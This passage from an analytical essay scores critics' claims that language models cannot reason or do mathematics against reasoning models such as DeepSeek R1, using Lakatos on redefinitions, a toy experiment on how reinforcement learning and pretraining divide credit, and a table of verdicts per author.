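3. Find out which of the four senses of "language prediction" the author meant: training objective, token-by-token generation, answering without long reasoning, or working without other programs.
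4. Ask which change to the system made the difference.
5. Apply the same label to critics and defenders, and to successes and failures.

The second step matters because the same result can refute one kind of claim and leave another untouched. R1 illustrates this for competition mathematics.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would refute it | Result for R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Autoregressive models can't do competition mathematics | An autoregressive model that does | Refuted |
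| Not sufficient | Text prediction alone won't produce competition mathematics | A model with no other training that does | Not refuted, because R1 had other training |
| Something else is necessary | A model needs a symbolic program while it solves the problem | A model that succeeds without one | Refuted |

The claim that language prediction is "not sufficient" is the safest of these to make, because developers give nearly every commercial model further training and so rarely test prediction alone at full scale. A critic deserves more credit for correctly naming what was missing. Marcus named symbolic programs and LeCun named a major redesign, but R1 answers questions without either.

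The people antirez criticised made a stronger claim, that LLMs are a dead end. This implies that no successful system will be developed from them. R1 is a counterexample in competition mathematics, since it began as a next-token predictor and kept the same network design.

The best evidence for the fourth step is a comparison between two systems that differ in one respect. R1-Zero and its base model come close, because DeepSeek changed only the training, though the training also made the answers longer. GPT-4o and o3-preview are a poor pair because they differ in training, length of reasoning, number of samples and practice on ARC puzzles, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effects.

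### Naming the exceptions in advance

Marcus once offered a bet that partly specified in advance what kind of system it covered. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, he wrote to Scott Alexander, the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten, that he and a colleague would find lots of reasoning failures in the model within a day of using it. The bet applied only if GPT-4 was "basically the same architecture but with more data". Alexander declined because he expected them to find failures too.

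The condition was fair because Marcus said beforehand what kind of change would cancel the bet. But "basically" and "lots" are too vague to pass the clairvoyance test, and OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's architecture, so the two men might have ended up arguing about whether the bet still stood.

Alexander replied that there was a 90% chance that the first system most people accept as AGI will descend in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3. He gave a 66% chance that it will also need no paradigm shift built around the neurosymbolic systems Marcus favours, and a 40% chance that it will need no further paradigm shift of any kind, only additions such as sensors and longer inputs.

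Each forecast includes the one before it, so subtracting gives the chance of each outcome. Alexander put 10% on a system that does not descend from GPT-3's kind of deep learning, 24% on a descendant with a shift of Marcus's kind, 26% on a descendant with some other shift, and 40% on a descendant with no shift. RLVR belongs in the 26% group if it is a paradigm shift and in the 40% group if it isn't. It would support Marcus's view only if a checker used in training counts as a neurosymbolic system. The forecasts can be scored only when people agree that AGI exists.

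### When a new definition is legitimate

In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) imagined a class discussing Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, $V-E+F=2$, where $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and $8-12+6=2$. But a square picture frame with diagonal joints at the corners has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, and $16-32+16=0$.

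One response to a counterexample is to give up the conjecture. In a passage quoted in Downing's (2019) reading notes, the pupil Gamma says that a single counterexample refutes a conjecture as effectively as ten. Another response is what Lakatos called monster-barring, which Downing describes as redefining a concept so that the proposed counterexample no longer applies. For example, a pupil might say that a picture frame was never a polyhedron. Someone who would have called R1 a language model the day before its success, but afterwards says it never was one, is doing the same thing.

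Lakatos also discussed exception-barring, in which a person accepts the counterexample and narrows the claim. Chollet did this when he wrote that reasoning systems can handle new problems, but only in domains their training covers well. LeCun did something similar when he accepted that language models work in mathematics and kept his claim about the physical world. The narrower claims may be correct, and each man can get credit for his from the date he made it, but the earlier, wider claims still need their own scores.

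A new definition can also be useful. The class invents the word "Eulerian" for solids that satisfy the formula, and The n-Category Café's *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) argues that the word picked out solids worth naming, those whose surface can be deformed into a sphere. "Reasoning model" may be a useful category for the same reason. Training by reward changes what the model's probabilities mean and how much it writes before it answers, and one can check both without knowing whose forecast benefits. But even if the category is useful in 2026, it does not change what someone meant by a forecast made in 2023.

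Lakatos's approach to history is a reason not to assume bad faith in critics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he thought historians should begin by treating scientists as trying, more or less rationally, to solve a problem as they saw it. When Bender and Koller wrote in 2020, a language model was usually a system trained on text prediction, and they defined it that way, so using that definition to read their claims now is not an evasion. The same reading is harder to defend for a complaint about ChatGPT, which had already had other training.

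### What the arguments over the label prove

In February 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper argued in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument, that calling today's chatbots next-token predictors misleads readers. She was responding to Tyler Austin Harper's claim in *The Atlantic* that LLMs guess which word is likely to follow another. Piper said that this describes only one stage of training. When she gave GPT-2's base model a question about a president, it continued the text with invented history, whereas current models answer the question and can do so in iambic pentameter if asked.

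Piper is right about the training objective, and her examples show how much a model's behaviour changes with further training. Her other arguments are weaker. She asks why a machine that could only produce the likeliest next token could write surprising text on request. But an instruction to write something surprising makes surprising words more likely, so a predictor could do that too. She also says that "almost all of the intelligent behavior" comes from work done after the predictor exists. But GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny, as she partly concedes, so it can't show how capable a modern base model is. The pass@k results suggest that a modern base model can already do a lot of mathematics.

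A reader of The Argument replied that LLMs are next-token predictors at every stage, and that fine-tuning and hidden instructions only shift the distribution, with almost all the information in the base model. The reader is right that LLMs generate text token by token. The claim about information also fits the earlier calculation, in which a drift of 3.2 nats was enough to raise a success rate from 2% to 90%. But since such a small drift can raise the success rate that much, the amount of information is a poor measure of the difference in ability.

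If Piper is right, a proof by Claude is not a success for next-token prediction, so it does not refute a critic who said that next-token predictors would never prove such a thing. If the reader is right, it does. The critic's forecast is therefore easier to refute under the more dismissive label, next-token prediction, than under the one defenders prefer.

"A layer on top" is also a misleading description of R1. Reinforcement learning changed the weights that pretraining had set, so there is no separate layer to remove that would leave the original predictor. The description better fits a chatbot connected to a search engine or code interpreter.

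Alexander took a different approach that month in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He compared AI companies to evolution, and next-token prediction to the way he thinks brains learn, by constantly predicting what they will sense next. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic isn't thinking about reproduction. Similarly, he argued, training a model by prediction doesn't mean that it works internally by working out which word usually comes next.

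His best evidence is a study by Anthropic researchers of how Claude decides where to break a line of text, which is a next-token prediction task. They found that the network represents its position in the line along a helix in a six-dimensional space, and rotates such curves to compare quantities. Nothing in the training objective specifies a helix, so we can't work out from the objective alone how a network does something or what it is unable to do.

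That refutes the inference "it was trained to predict text, so it can't reason", but it does not establish that any particular model can reason. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten likewise wrote that models may or may not be intelligent, but the label has no bearing on whether they are. Alexander's argument also depends less on neuroscience than his comparison suggests. Even if the theory that brains learn by prediction is false, a training objective does not determine the mechanism that training produces.

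A forecast and the argument for it need separate scores. A critic could correctly forecast that a 2022 model would fail at long proofs but give a bad reason, such as that predictors can't represent numbers. Another could identify the right obstacle but get the date wrong.

The May 2026 post *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* argues more narrowly that the term refers to base training, which is only the first step. If everyone adopted this usage, the first of the four senses would have its own name and much of the confusion would go away. But we would still need to score a critic who used the term differently in 2023 on what he meant.

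Other people distinguish systems by whether they use outside programs. In an online exchange about an entry for the ARC puzzles, one person objected that it was not an LLM solution, because it combined a language model with scaffolding (programs that organise the model's work) and a search over candidate programs. The entry's author replied with a parody in which a sceptic says that humans will never send anyone to the moon. Told that they did so in 1969, the sceptic answers that it wasn't humans, it was humans plus culture, organisations and science.

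The parody shows that people can defend almost any claim about what a thing can't do by crediting its surroundings, but not that the distinction is useless. The objector replied that some theories do treat thinking as spread across people and institutions, and that it matters which part of a system is easy to scale up. A developer deciding whether to buy more computers or write better search programs needs to know which one produced the gain.

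At the end of the parody, the defender asks the sceptic to name a feat that smart humans with a fairly simple organisation won't manage within 15 years, and the sceptic can't. That is the right challenge for someone who thinks scaffolding changes everything. If the forecast covers the model and any straightforward scaffolding, nobody has to argue later about what counts as part of the model.

### The consistency test

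Suppose reasoning models solve half of a set of problems. A critic who counts them as LLMs only when they fail will find that LLMs failed every time, and a defender who does the reverse will find the opposite. Neither has tested anything, because each would get the same result whatever the models did.

A critic who excludes reasoning models from "LLMs" when they succeed can't include them when they fail. If reinforcement learning disqualifies R1's olympiad answers as evidence about LLMs, it also disqualifies R1's mistakes on a puzzle. A critic can be consistent by classifying systems on something other than the outcome, such as whether the model ran code.

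Marcus nearly passes this test, because he explains both the failures in Apple's puzzle study and the successes on similar puzzles by whether the model had an interpreter. But by the same rule, he must count OpenAI's 2025 olympiad result as a success for a neural network alone, if the company's statement that the model used no tools is accurate. He could instead call that model a hybrid because its training used a checker, but then he would also have to call the models in Apple's study hybrids if their developers trained them the same way.

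Kambhampati can exclude reasoning models from his older claim that LLMs can't plan, because he gave those models a separate name. If he does, his maze experiments on models trained to write out reasoning are evidence about the newer category. LeCun kept calling reasoning models autoregressive LLMs, so his forecasts clearly cover them, and their success in mathematics counts against him.

Defenders who claimed that scaling up pretraining would be enough can't count a success that needed reinforcement learning. Few of them made the claim that strongly in the texts at hand. Alexander said before GPT-4 that he was "close to 50-50" on whether larger networks would develop the ability to model the world without anyone building it in. He objected mainly to Marcus's confidence that they wouldn't. Sutskever said in 2023 that the paradigm would change, and according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's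 November 2025 interview* (2025), he later dated the age of scaling to 2020–2025, give or take a few years.

Bubeck accurately describes how the olympiad model writes when he calls it a next-word prediction machine, but its medal isn't evidence that training on text prediction alone would have been enough to win it.

### Why credit can't be divided

If the stages of training only work together, there is no single answer to how much of the ability came from each one. Many people want to settle the argument by asking that question.

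Reinforcement learning makes rewarded responses more likely, so the network must sometimes write a response worth rewarding. A network with random weights picks tokens more or less at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing one particular ten-token answer is about 1 in $10^{50}$. Many different texts may be correct, but far too few for R1-Zero's 5.3 million responses to be likely to include one, and a real proof is far longer than ten tokens. Training from random weights would almost never produce a correct proof to reward.

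AlphaZero could learn from random weights because even a Go game between two random players has a winner, so every game produces a signal. Most random strings are not valid proofs, so a language model starting from random weights would rarely get a signal.

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, described a failure of this kind in Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He worked on a project to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. At first the agent pressed keys and clicked almost at random, and it was rewarded too rarely to learn anything. Karpathy said "you have to get the language model first", and developers now train such agents on top of language models.

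Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied a small case where both stages matter. The task is to multiply 50 numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. A quarter of the training texts show the running products, and the rest give only the final answer. For the inputs $+1,-1,-1$, a text with the running products would continue $+1,-1,+1$, and a text with only the answer would give $+1$.

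A network easily learns the texts that show the working, because each step multiplies two numbers. It doesn't learn to produce the answer to 50 inputs in one step in any reasonable amount of training, so it guesses. After about ten million examples, a network trained only on next-token prediction still had 50% accuracy, the same as chance, when it was tested by taking the most likely token at each step.

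The reason is that the network learned how often people skip the steps. Let $p$ be the share of worked texts. A worked text always begins with the first input, and a short one happens to begin with the same number half the time. Once the network has written that number, continuing is likelier than stopping only if

$$p>\frac{1-p}{2},\quad\text{that is, } p>\frac13.$$

Tsilivis and colleagues found the same threshold in their experiments. With $p=0.25$, the network stops and guesses, although it can do the calculation.

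Now reward correct answers. Worked attempts are always right and short ones are right half the time, so among the correct attempts the share of worked ones is

$$p'=\frac{p}{p+\frac{1-p}{2}}=\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.375}=0.4.$$

In this idealised version, one round of training on the correct attempts takes the network past the threshold. A network that starts at $p=0.01$ needs six rounds. In the experiments, reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 100% after very few examples. When the researchers started it too early in pretraining, it sometimes failed even though the answers got longer.

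The experiment models one part of the dispute well, because the network learned the method from text and reinforcement learning taught it to use the method. But the experiment assumes that the training text already contained correct worked solutions, which may not be true for a new theorem.

The experiment also shows that reinforcement learning isn't always necessary. Next-token prediction alone was enough when three quarters of the texts showed worked solutions, or, after long training, when there were only 11 or 12 numbers to multiply. The s1 model also learned to write long reasoning by imitation, though the model it imitated had received further training. The case that some pretraining is necessary is therefore stronger than the case that reinforcement learning is. The evidence supports the claim that developers used both, and that their reasoning models would not work as they do if either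 had been missing.

How much of R1-Zero's performance is credited to pretraining and how much to reinforcement learning depends on which is counted first. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning, so counting pretraining first credits it with 15.6 points and reinforcement learning with 62.3. But reinforcement learning on random weights would have scored about zero, so counting reinforcement learning first credits pretraining with all 77.9 points. Averaging the two orders gives pretraining about 47 points and reinforcement learning 31, but the average is no more correct than either order.

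As Lambert recalls, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake in 2016, with learning from unlabelled data as the bulk of it, learning from labelled examples as the icing, and reinforcement learning as the cherry. He was comparing how much information each kind of learning gives a system. R1-Zero fits that comparison well, since its reinforcement learning used at most about 1.4% as many tokens as its pretraining. But the reinforcement learning raised its score fivefold, so the amount of information doesn't settle which kind of learning gets credit for the ability.

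When a system needs both language prediction and reinforcement learning, critics can be right that prediction was not sufficient, and defenders can be right that it was essential. Neither side can use the contribution of one stage to show that it was mostly right.

### The verdicts

The table scores one main claim for each author, and two for Marcus. Each middle column shows the claim's score if "LLM" or "language prediction" has the meaning given at the top of the column. "Wrong" means a system whose design is public has done what the claim ruled out. "Probably wrong" means the score depends on a developer's own account or on incomplete evidence. "Stands" means only that nobody has produced a counterexample. "No claim" means the author's words don't cover that meaning.

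| Author and claim | Only training was text prediction | Generates token by token | Answers without long reasoning | Works without other programs | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2023–24: autoregressive LLMs are doomed and not good for mathematics | Stands | Wrong | Stands | Wrong | He blamed token-by-token generation, and R1 does competition mathematics that way. His claims about the physical world are not testable by mathematics. |
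| Marcus, 2022: more pretraining alone won't fix reasoning | Stands | No claim | No claim | No claim | Every known system that does research mathematics had further training. |
| Marcus, 2018–25: AI needs symbolic programs | Open | No claim | No claim | Probably wrong | R1's training used a checker, but nobody has shown that it had to. The 2025 olympiad models apparently worked without one. |
| Chollet, 2024: LLMs reuse stored solutions and can't build new ones | Stands | Probably wrong | Stands | Probably wrong | He exempted added search in advance, but R1 has no outside search, and a disproof of an open conjecture is hard to call a stored solution. |
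| Kambhampati, before o1: LLMs can't plan on their own | Stands | Probably wrong | Stands | Probably wrong | o1 did much better on his group's planning tests. His later claim that reasoning models retrieve is not testable by mathematics. |
| Bender and Koller, 2020: a system trained only on form can't learn meaning | Not testable by mathematics | No claim | No claim | No claim | A correct proof doesn't show that the system knows what a speaker intends, and reward from a checker goes beyond form. |
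| Sutskever, 2023: good enough next-token prediction could surpass people | Open | No claim | No claim | No claim | Nobody has built a predictor good enough to test it, and he expected other methods to join it. |

Most of the critics do better in the columns for training and long reasoning, so the verdict depends on which reading fits what each critic said. LeCun's words fit token-by-token generation, and on that reading he was wrong about mathematics. Marcus's 2022 claim was about scaling up pretraining, and it stands. Chollet is harder to place because his complaint about single answers and his exemption for search suggest that he had both long reasoning and outside programs in mind, and he gets a different verdict on each.

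Several of the "stands" entries are also less secure than they look. A developer could in principle pretrain a very large model on text alone, ask it for long worked solutions and check them in Lean. If that model proved a new theorem, the first column would change for LeCun, Marcus, Chollet and Kambhampati. No company has an obvious commercial reason to run this experiment, because reinforcement learning is a cheaper way to make the same model useful.
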